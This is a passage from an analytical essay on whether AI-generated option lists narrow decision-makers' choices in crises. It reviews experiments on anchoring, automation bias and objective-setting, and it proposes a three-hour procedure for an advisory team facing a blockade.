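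The staff playing China backed down against the human team but seized the two islands from GPT-4's side, having read its caution as a lack of commitment. This does not show that caution failed, because there was only one game, the Chinese team consisted of Americans, and that team had not been fully separated from the human team's discussions. GPT-4 also ignored some questions, which the organisers chose not to repeat, though an adviser could have asked them again.

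In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the researcher Alex de Waal describes asking Claude to write a memo to the American president about joining Israel in an attack on Iran, using only material published by 26 February 2026. The memo gave a rapid collapse of the Iranian government only a 10 to 15 percent chance and warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. It ended by urging the president to weigh the attack against alternatives, namely covert sabotage, security commitments to Israel, "maximum-pressure" sanctions and security arrangements in the Gulf.

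In the memo, Claude argued strongly for caution but did not list an offer to Iran among the alternatives. De Waal had asked for outcomes and risks, not options, so the list of alternatives at the end was an afterthought. One memo also can't show what Claude usually writes, but this one shows how a warning against war can leave a president with few options except other kinds of pressure.

GPT-4 and Claude were each asked about a confrontation, and both gave restrained advice without concessions. In the nuclear benchmark, the models that rejected the arms control menu were asked about an agreement, and all of them proposed terms. Models may therefore tend to propose concessions only when the question already points towards a deal. If so, an adviser who asks how to respond to the blockade would be less likely to get a concession, the option the leader most needs to see, than one who asks what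 agreement could end it. The evidence for this is limited to one game, one memo and 14 written answers.

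## What people do after they have seen an AI's suggestions

If the adviser's page contains no offer to the blockading government, the leader and her ministers can still think of one themselves. How likely they are to do so depends on s, the share by which a list reduces a group's own chance of finding the good option. Experiments on part-list cueing and fixation suggest that s is above zero when people recall word lists or design coffee cups. In newer trials, people work with an AI model and researchers record what they hand in.

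These trials are hard to interpret because someone with an AI model can submit a longer list just by copying the model's, so a longer list doesn't prove that anyone looked further. A better measure would be the number of good options people added to the model's list, but the trials mostly measured other things.

### Business students and a company losing money

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomized trial with 305 MBA students. The trial compared AI help that started while people were still defining the problem with help that started only when they were coming up with alternatives and evaluating them.

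*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024) is a preregistration of what appears to be the same trial. Students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, write down the possible causes, list every strategic option they could see, and say which was best. One group would work without AI, a second would use an AI model both to identify causes and to develop options, and a third would use it only to develop options. The researchers planned to randomly assign 112 students to each group, balancing the groups by gender and by whether students had worked in consulting.

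Students who used AI listed more alternatives, as the researchers had expected from earlier studies. But their alternatives showed less "strategic focus" if they had used AI from the start, while defining the problem, and not if they had used it only for ideas and evaluation.

### What less strategic focus means

"Less focus" probably means that a smaller number or share of the options were strategic rather than operational. The summary of the working paper does not define the term, but this is the closest measure in the registration. The term probably does not mean that the options were more varied, which would be good news for a leader who wants a wide choice. Two coders who did not know which group a student was in would classify the options. Leaving a market would presumably count as strategic, and renegotiating a contract with a supplier as operational.

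If this is the right measure, less focus means that more of the list consisted of practical fixes. It still matters whether the researchers used the number of strategic options or their share of the list. Suppose a student lists four options without AI, three of them strategic. With AI, she might list eight, four of them strategic. The share falls from 75 to 50 percent, but she has one more strategic option. If only two of the eight are strategic, the share falls to 25 percent and she has one fewer strategic option. The published result is compatible with either case.

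For the leader facing the blockade, the strategic options are to resist, bargain or wait, and the operational ones include the convoy's route and the number of frigates. A list that kept all three strategic options and added twelve operational ones would not narrow her choice by the definition used here, although she might have trouble finding the strategic ones among the rest. A list of only the twelve operational options could narrow her choice badly.

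The registration also included a plan to record whether each option would have the company continue its strategy, expand or leave the business. This comes closer to measuring range, because it would show whether a student had considered more than one direction. None of the planned main outcomes distinguishes between options that students copied from the model and those they added themselves, so the trial is better evidence of what students wrote down than of how hard they searched for options.

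### Is the AI's diagnosis an anchor?

The INSEAD researchers propose that using a model early on influences how people understand the problem, which then limits where they look for solutions. They call this effect a "cognitive anchor", in the loose sense of anchoring. They did not test this explanation in the trial. They reached it by what they call an abductive approach, which means starting from a surprising result and looking for the best explanation.

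The explanation is plausible and fits the first hours of the Cuban missile crisis, when nearly every option was a kind of attack. But at least three other explanations would also fit the INSEAD result.

If the trial followed the registered plan, the group that used AI to define the problem also used it for options. These students therefore had more AI help, and no group had AI only for defining the problem. The drop in focus could come from the amount of help rather than its timing.

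The students may also have worked down the model's list of causes and written a remedy for each. If the model gave eight reasons for falling profits, such as late deliveries and high rents, the students would naturally have written eight operational remedies. This would have been thorough, but it might not have changed their view of the company at all.

The influence may instead come from the earlier conversation with the model. A model that has just written a page about late deliveries is more likely to suggest faster vans. If so, opening a new conversation before asking for options would solve the problem, but it would do little if the idea were already fixed in the student's mind. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing students the AI's diagnosis and then having them list options without the model.

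Early AI help would be easier to accept if it gave people a better understanding of the problem, but *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) found no evidence that GPT-4o helped designers reframe problems. The study tried giving designers problem descriptions written by the model, taking them through a nine-step method with its help, and letting them talk to it however they liked. By contrast, *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, another INSEAD working paper, found in four randomized experiments that analytical frameworks broadened the strategies people considered.

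### Three minutes with a chatbot

The leader's adviser has three hours, and the INSEAD summary doesn't cover time pressure. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested AI help and time pressure together. Its 348 participants had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. Each watched pitch videos for two start-ups, one selling a water-filter bottle and the other a charging and storage device for power sockets, and listed the pros and cons of each as an investor would. They then predicted which company would do better. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per company, including watching the video.

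The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories for each company, such as costs, market size and value to customers, so a participant could cover 20 at most. They also checked the predictions against what had happened to the companies.

| | Categories covered, no AI | Categories covered, with AI | Correct prediction, no AI | Correct prediction, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 4.1 | 9.4 | 62% | 66% |
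| Three minutes | 3.2 | 4.2 | 54% | 65% |

The chatbot more than doubled the range of things people considered when they had no time limit, but added only about one category when they did. People who had both the chatbot and the time limit also felt more rushed than any other group. AI may therefore not make up for a lack of time, as some advisers might hope.

But the gain of five categories partly reflects how the researchers set up the chatbot. They told it to give pros and cons on the same strategic criteria they used to score answers, so a participant who copied its answer would score well without thinking of any pros or cons.

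None of the differences in prediction was statistically significant. The gap under time pressure, 54 against 65 percent, is large enough that a bigger study might confirm it. However, the researchers excluded 62 of the people they recruited, and the hurried group with AI ended up the smallest, with 71 people. If those who coped worst dropped out, the results of those who remained would look better than they should.

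What the participants remembered may matter more for a cabinet. People with the chatbot remembered fewer of their own points than people without it did, and they remembered the AI's points less well still. They also felt less ownership of their lists. A minister who has forgotten an option by the time of the meeting can't propose it, and one who doesn't feel that it is hers may not defend it when somebody objects, so an option on the list may never enter the consideration set.

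The study counted reasons for and against two companies that the experimenters had chosen, so it can't show whether the chatbot would have helped people think of a third or stopped them. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, 2026), a much smaller pilot, has a similar limit because it counted perspectives but not proposed actions. Its 29 participants considered a company that was hiding a product defect, and the nine who had to use AI mentioned more perspectives on average. Choi also recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the pilot is little more than a reason to run a larger study.

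### Keeping nearly all of the text or almost none

Writing experiments come closer to showing how people treat a model's output, because researchers can trace the model's words into the finished work. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two such experiments. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a pitch for a digital camera from a list of its features. Half the people in each experiment had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise ignore.

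The researchers saved each person's text every five seconds, along with the whole conversation with the assistant. They calculated what share of the final text came from the model by looking for sequences of words that first appeared in one of its answers. They used sequences of ten words for stories and three for the much shorter pitches, and excluded any sequence the person had typed into the request.

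Most people kept either a great deal of the AI's text or very little of it. The calculation of when a list helps did not account for this split, because it treated s as a single number. Suppose the good option has a 10 percent chance of being on the list and an adviser has a 40 percent chance of finding it alone. If he reads the list and then searches as hard as before, his overall chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. If he stops searching, it is 0.1. A group split evenly between these two kinds of adviser averages 0.28, the same as if every adviser had searched at half strength. But each adviser's own chance is either 0.46 or 0.1, so a leader with only one adviser would want to know whether he keeps searching after reading the list.

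In the story experiment, people who kept little AI text still used the assistant. They sent it almost three requests on average and were more likely than the others to ask for a complete draft. They read what it wrote and then mostly wrote their own text. Their stories were about as varied as those of people who had no AI, while the stories of people who kept a lot of AI text were clearly more alike.

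Overall, work written with AI was more alike than work written without it. Jo and Raghavan compared the two using seven embedding measures, under both kinds of reward in both experiments, and found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 comparisons. But the finished pieces were much more varied than the assistant's first drafts, so people moved away from what they were first shown. The story writers' work ended up more alike even though they had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the assistant. No group had the assistant from the first minute, so it is unclear how much the planning helped.

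### Paying people to be different

Jo and Raghavan also varied how people could earn a bonus. Half could earn one for quality, judged against a fixed standard that anyone could meet. The others were told to stand out from thousands of entries, and only the most original would earn one.

In the camera experiment, AI users whose bonus depended on originality wrote significantly more varied pitches than those whose bonus depended on quality, by six of the seven measures. The typical writer paid for originality took 67 percent of the text from the AI, compared with 87 percent in the group paid for quality. The differences in the smaller story experiment were mostly in the same direction but weren't significant. Even when paid for originality, AI users produced less varied work than people writing without AI. People paid for originality produced work of slightly lower technical quality than people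 paid for quality, although having the AI raised technical quality under either bonus.

This gives some support to the view that people can keep looking for options after seeing a list. Asking people for something different had not been enough with the imaginary creatures, whereas the bonus reduced the AI's influence on the pitches but did not eliminate it. However, the two groups differed in more than the word "original", because one was in a competition with few winners and the other only had to reach a pass mark. Competition itself may therefore have made people work harder. A leader could praise advisers who find options the list left out, but a minister advising the leader gets her main rewards from elsewhere, such as her party or department.

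The extra variety seems to have come mainly from people's own editing. In the story experiment, those paid for originality spent up to 50 percent more time writing requests to the assistant but gained little from it. In the camera experiment, they put hardly any more effort into their requests, yet their pitches were much more varied. If the same holds for lists of options, an adviser may gain more from setting the list aside and thinking for ten minutes than from asking the model for ten more responses.

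In the story experiment, people who kept a lot of AI text reported more experience of writing with AI, averaging 1.84 on a five-point scale against 1.26 for those who kept little. Jo and Raghavan had not planned this comparison in advance, and experience may be correlated with other things, such as a wish to finish quickly. They found no sign that experienced users wrote more sophisticated requests. This gives some support to the worry that officials who use a chatbot every day would question it less than the experts at the Carnegie workshop did.

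Heavy users also said the result was their own work, written in their own voice. In the start-up study, by contrast, people with a chatbot felt less ownership of their lists. The tasks may explain the difference, since editing a story gives a person more to do than collecting pros and cons.

However, the amount of text people copy is a poor measure of how much they search for other options. An adviser who reworded the model's entire list without adding an option would look independent in Jo and Raghavan's data. An adviser who copied all ten entries and added an eleventh that ended the blockade would look dependent on the model.

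### Cadets, officials and machine advice

The people in these trials were students, managers and online volunteers. Research on the security professions is mostly about whether people trust a machine's advice too much or too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of about the same age who had also been to university.

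Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

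In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time and the cadets 3.9 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when an adviser, machine or human, was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference among the public.

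Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may protect people from automation bias, but they say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public sample came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with people who were already right and had no reason to switch. For the public, it is based on 1,592 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (about 1,580, from 702 people with five rounds each and AI advice in 45 percent of rounds).

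Distrusting a machine can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The argument that AI-generated lists narrow leaders' choices includes a similar claim, that a good list is more likely than a bad one to end the search for options.

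An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, with 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and that the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. This does not necessarily conflict with the writing experiments, where experienced users relied on the AI more. Knowing how AI works is different from being used to writing with it, and misidentifying an aircraft is an error, while keeping a model's sentence in a story is not.

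The aircraft task has only two answers, friend or enemy, and both are on the screen. A cadet can accept or reject the machine's answer but has no other options to look for. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Their experiment measured only errors of commission. Overlooking a missing option is much closer to an error of omission, because the leader fails to make an offer that nothing on the page prompted her to consider. The cadets' good result is therefore weak evidence that officers would notice an option missing from a list.

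Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, used tasks that were more like a crisis. According to the school, he ran two large simulations in which military and policy professionals faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as an aid, or with AI that had the authority to make decisions. When the AI was in charge of several parts of the response, people hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people usually do in such exercises. Whyte argues that past exposure to a technology does not determine how leaders react, because a new system makes them unsure of what it can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible.

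The adviser's page is an aid, so this evidence suggests that the leader's meeting would go much as it would have without AI. That may be reassuring about her willingness to decide, but leaders can narrow their choices without AI too, as Kennedy did when he asked his vice president to choose between options one and two. If she hesitates and asks for more intelligence, she might use the delay to look for another option or to check the ten she has.

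### The experiment that is missing

| Study | Participants | Task | When the AI came in | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* | 305 MBA students | Options for a business | While defining the problem, or only for ideas and evaluation | Number of alternatives, strategic focus |
| *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* | 348 people with strategy experience | Judging two start-ups | While listing pros and cons | Range of considerations, accuracy of predictions |
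| Jo and Raghavan | 200 and 400 online volunteers | A story, a camera pitch | While writing | Similarity of texts, share taken from AI |
| Choi | 29 online volunteers | An ethical dilemma | Before the final answer | Perspectives mentioned, excluding actions |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Identifying aircraft | After a first answer | Switching on right or wrong advice |
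| Whyte, as described by the VCU Wilder School | Military and policy professionals | Simulated crises | As an aid, or with authority to decide | Hesitation, uncertainty, requests for intelligence |

The only study that involved a crisis did not count options, so the evidence on options comes from other settings. Filling this gap would take an experiment in which crisis teams work through the same scenario with and without an AI-generated list, and researchers score the options each team considers.

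Such an experiment could measure s directly. The researchers would choose an option that experts think is good, such as exchanging fishing rights for free passage, and leave it off the list. Suppose 20 of 50 teams without a list raise the exchange themselves, and only 10 of 50 teams with the list do. The list has then halved the chance that a team raises it, so s is 0.5. If 20 teams in each group raise it, there is no sign that the list did harm. A separate group with an unedited list from a real model would show q, which is how often the model supplies the good option.

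Someone would have to edit the transcripts before scoring, because coders who read a minister's reference to "option four" will know that her team had a list. The coders would also need a rule for distinguishing options a team considered from those it only mentioned, like the blockade on the first morning in 1962.

The experiment would also need many people. Even with 50 teams in each group, a result of 20 teams in one group against 10 in the other would leave the true difference anywhere between about 2 and 38 percentage points. Teams of five would require 500 participants, and it is hard to recruit that many experienced officials. Researchers could get more data from each team by leaving several good options off the list, and they could include the comparison in crisis exercises that officers at staff colleges already take part in.

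## Procedures meant to keep a list from closing the search

Until someone runs that experiment, the adviser has to decide when to show the leader his page of ten options and what her team should do first. Based on the earlier formula, he could keep the benefit of a list without the harm by lowering s, which means getting people to do more of their own thinking, or by raising q, which means getting a better list from the model. Most of the methods below have some supporting evidence, but little of it comes from crises, and all of them take up some of the three hours.

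### Objectives before options

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people usually approach decisions backwards, looking for alternatives before they have worked out what they want. Keeney (2021) recommends defining the decision, then listing every objective it should achieve, and only then creating alternatives.

Each objective gives people a new place to start searching. Ministers who begin with a convoy will probably think of other convoys. If they begin with "keep the islanders fed", they may also think of rationing or asking the Red Cross to deliver food. "Let the other government stop without looking beaten" may lead them to consider a fishing agreement.

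The method depends on people knowing their own objectives, but they often overlook many of them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 and matched these to what they had written. In all three studies they had missed about half. Of the students who ranked their objectives a week later, 35 percent had originally left out the one they ranked first. Even with a week to think and a reminder, students looking for internships thought of only 6.8 objectives on average and missed 7.9.

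The master list may have exaggerated how much people missed, because it is easy to tick a sensible-looking line. But when the internship students rated their objectives out of 9, the missed ones averaged 6.8, close to the 7.4 they gave their own. They gave only 2.9 to an objective the researchers had made up, which suggests they weren't just approving everything.

Keeney also interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software for about an hour each. Together they named 39 objectives for the company, but the average executive named only 14. People with different jobs would naturally mention different things, but a cabinet may be more like these executives than like a class of students. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that overlooking objectives leads to worse decisions.

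*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) provides some evidence that thinking about objectives helps people find options. In its first study, people facing important personal decisions identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and those they missed were as good on average as those they found. In four further studies, using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives. This is more encouraging than the finding that people's later ideas are worse than their earlier ones. Both results could hold if looking for more ideas along the same line of thought works badly and starting from a different objective works better.

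Listing objectives takes fairly little time. The first MBA study took about 15 minutes, including the ticking and ranking. But a leader can't list every objective at the start of a crisis. In 1962, avoiding a surprise attack became a test for every plan only after people had objected to the air strike, so a team would need to revisit its list of objectives as the argument went on.

### Adding to a list before judging it

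In experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, participants who saw a shortened fault tree mostly failed to allow for the missing branches. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found that managers who added their own causes to a shortened tree before judging it corrected much of this error. Writing down a missing cause probably helped because it put the cause on the page with the others.

For the adviser, this means leaving blank lines under the ten options and asking ministers to fill them before anyone discusses which option is best. How he asks seems to matter a great deal. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, then got a second chance with one of six instructions.

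| Second instruction | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that most people miss over half, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |
| The same warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
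| The same warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |

Four in five students added nothing when given the first instruction, which is close to asking "Has anyone got anything to add?" The warning made students add about five times as many objectives. Students added the most when asked for nine, although the average student stopped well short of that. They rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so most of the additions were probably not padding.

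This warning was more specific than the fault tree's caution, which may be why it worked better. People were told that they typically list less than half of their important objectives and can usually find more with a little effort, and were immediately asked to do so. The adviser could replace an AI model's usual caution with "Lists like this usually miss several good options. Please add at least five."

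Objectives are easier to add than options, though, because people only have to ask themselves what they want. Gettys's students had to think of actions, and paying them for good ideas made little difference. The fault tree remedy concerned causes rather than actions. Prompting leaders for five more responses to a blockade probably won't produce five good ones.

### People first, machine second

A team could avoid much of the risk by writing its own options before anyone sees the model's. The best evidence for this comes from another of the 2010 experiments, in which Bond and colleagues asked 158 MBA students to list their objectives in choosing a programme. Some started with a blank page, and others saw four sample objectives at the top of theirs, such as the school's reputation and ranking. When they saw the master list, students who had started with a blank page recognised an average of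 7.9 objectives they had missed, compared with 10.8 for those who had seen the samples.

Like the memory experiments, this result suggests that s is above zero, and it involves a decision the students had recently made in real life. But if some students did not count the four samples as their own when they matched their lists, the difference would look larger than it was. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own objectives before consulting a template, and group members to do so before talking to each other. An AI-generated list of options is a kind of template, so the same advice would apply.

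In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of AI use affects brainstorming. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as the claim that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others had to write at least three ideas of their own first. The people who started alone ended up with ideas that overlapped less with the model's, and they felt more ownership of their ideas.

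There is only weak evidence that people who wrote their own ideas first searched more widely. They produced slightly more ideas, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and their ideas were no more diverse. The researchers measured overlap with the model by counting shared words, and people who write three ideas before seeing the model's will almost inevitably share fewer words with it. The study also had no group without AI. Writing first took an average of 711 seconds, compared with 575, but times varied so much between people that this difference could also be due to chance.

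Another way to keep people thinking is to have the model ask questions instead of giving answers. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports two experiments in which people whose AI asked them questions produced more diverse ideas than people whose AI wrote the idea in one go. The difference in the second experiment was about 0.4 standard deviations. Both kinds of help improved the rated quality of ideas by about half a standard deviation over having no AI, so the extra diversity doesn't seem to have reduced quality.

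Before asking for a list, an adviser could have the model ask him questions, such as what the blockading government could announce as a victory or which of the island's needs is most urgent. But answering takes longer than reading ten options, so a leader with twenty minutes might reasonably prefer the options.

### Organised disagreement

A team can also have people argue for different options. In 1972 Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials with different views make their cases to the president directly, instead of settling their differences first and bringing him one recommendation. A neutral official, whom George called the custodian, makes sure the debate is fair. If nobody is speaking for a promising option, the custodian finds someone who will. An option that comes from an AI-generated list and has no sponsor could get one this way.

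George thought the method worked only if the advocates had roughly equal information, influence and skill at argument, if the president took part, and if there was enough time. He also warned that the custodian should not be an advocate. An adviser who chose the model, wrote the prompt and trimmed the list would therefore be a poor custodian, particularly if he had a favourite option. AI could help make the advocates more equal, since a small foreign ministry could use a model to prepare its case against a defence ministry with hundreds of planners.

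On 19 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers split into groups to write papers for the blockade and the air strike, then exchanged and criticised them. This forced each side to deal with objections in detail, but it also organised the discussion around two options. A debate between the first two entries on an AI-generated list of ten could leave little attention for the other eight or for options missing from the list.

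Under devil's advocacy, a group appoints someone to attack its preferred plan. Dialectical inquiry instead has two subgroups argue for plans based on opposite assumptions. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups using either method made better recommendations on a business case than the consensus groups did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the decision. That difference could matter to a cabinet whose members have to carry out the decision together.

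The experiment measured the quality of recommendations, not the range of options. Criticism can still produce new options if people respond to an objection by changing the plan, as Anderson found in the records of 1962. Assigned criticism may also work less well than real disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups with a member who sincerely disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups with an appointed devil's advocate. An AI model told to attack the convoy plan is also playing a part, and everyone in the room knows it. It might help most by giving better arguments to a minister who already has doubts.

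### Changing what the model writes

The simplest way to change the machine's list is to ask for unusual answers. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which means asking for several responses and the probability of each instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the output roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. The adviser could ask for ten responses to the blockade, including at least five that an ordinary adviser would have less than a one in ten chance of suggesting.

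The model generates the stated probabilities as text, like the rest of its answer, so a leader shouldn't treat them as measurements. The leader also needs time to weed out bad options. If a specialist takes ten minutes to check each option, five unusual ones add 50 minutes of staff work.

Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch reported in 2024 that generating ideas in stages also makes them more varied. They had GPT-4 write short titles for product ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then describe each one. The ideas became almost as varied as those from groups of students. In a crisis, the adviser could have the model first list kinds of response, then write no more than two options of each kind. This would prevent a list of eight convoy plans, but it wouldn't add any kind of response that the model fails to generate.

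Such changes can also affect how aggressive the answers are. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested lower temperatures and the addition of fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, running each version ten times.

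| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to think about balancing its objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt lowered the score by only 8 percent. The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had already been rare. Violent actions fell by more than 80 percent, both with that instruction and at the lowest temperature. Scores still rose during the game in every version, but they ended about 40 percent lower than with the original settings.

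These are large effects for changes that take seconds to make. But Mistral-7B escalated readily to begin with, so a model that is already cautious might change much less. Elbaum and Panter point out that some escalation can be desirable in a real crisis, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice.

The options were not necessarily more varied, either. Countries' scores ranged from about 1 to 12 at a temperature of 1 but only from about 1 to 5 at 0.01, so the outcomes became more alike. But two very different actions can have the same score, so the scores can't show whether the options became more varied. De-escalatory actions became more frequent, which might have added a kind of action that was rare before. Elbaum and Panter did not count the kinds of action, and the model could choose only from the 27 actions on the menu.

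The two changes probably affect variety differently. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely answers rarer, whether they are violent or peaceful, so the setting that reduced escalation in this wargame could remove the most peaceful option from another list. An instruction to think about de-escalation makes certain answers more likely. If an adviser wants both restraint and variety, it seems safer to keep the temperature at its normal setting and ask separately for options that use force, options that avoid it and options that offer the other side something.

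### A three-hour procedure

The methods can be combined. The following procedure is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. Suppose the leader facing the blockade has six advisers and three hours to decide. One more official works with the AI models in another room.

| Minutes | The six advisers | The official with the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Each lists objectives alone, then tries to double the list | Asks models from three companies for options, including terms that could end the blockade |
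| 15–40 | They merge their objectives, and each writes options alone, going through the objectives one by one | Removes duplicates and sorts the models' options into kinds |
| 40–60 | They read all the options, human and machine, on one unsigned list | Looks up facts they ask for |
| 60–75 | They ask what every list has left out | Puts the same question to the models |
| 75–180 | They argue about the best four or five in front of the leader, with an advocate and a critic for each, and she chooses | Checks legal limits and available ships with specialists |

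The question at minute 60 needs some structure, because people are bad at noticing gaps in a list by looking at it. The advisers could mark which options serve each of their objectives. If "let the other government stop without looking beaten" has no mark beside it, they can spend the next ten minutes looking for an option that serves it. They could then look for assumptions that all the options share, such as that their own government must make the first move. Asking models from several companies what is missing is a useful supplement to this check but a poor replacement for it, because the models may share the same gaps.

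The earlier formula can show what the procedure might gain. A group working for the full time without AI had a 40 percent chance of finding the good option. Suppose the shorter search here lowers that to 30 percent, but the list doesn't interfere because it arrives afterwards. If the models' lists have a 60 percent chance of containing the option, the overall chance of finding it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, slightly better than the 0.68 from reading the list first. If the lists have only a 10 percent chance of containing it, the overall chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is better than the 0.28 from reading a poor list first but worse than the 0.40 from using no list. With these numbers, the procedure is better than using no list only if the lists contain the good option more than about 14 percent of the time.

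This procedure would save time mainly because the official and the models work while the advisers are thinking. The advisers would also spend less time on options that serve none of their objectives, and they wouldn't each have to read three repetitive lists. But the official's sorting could hide an option. If he files the fishing agreement under "sanctions and other economic measures", for example, the advisers may never notice it, so one of them should look through the unsorted lists.

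The procedure would fail if the advisers had asked a chatbot about the blockade before the meeting, since they could no longer write their own options first. Officials who use chatbots every day may well do this. Some objectives are also too awkward to write down. No minister wants to risk leaking a page that lists "keep the coalition together until the election", yet that objective may determine which options the leader will accept.

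If the advisers have twenty minutes instead of three hours, they will have to skip most of the steps. They could still spend five minutes writing options alone before reading the machine's, which is probably the step most worth keeping. And if everyone has misread the blockade as the start of an invasion, they will write objectives for an invasion and give the models the same mistaken account of events, so all the lists will agree.
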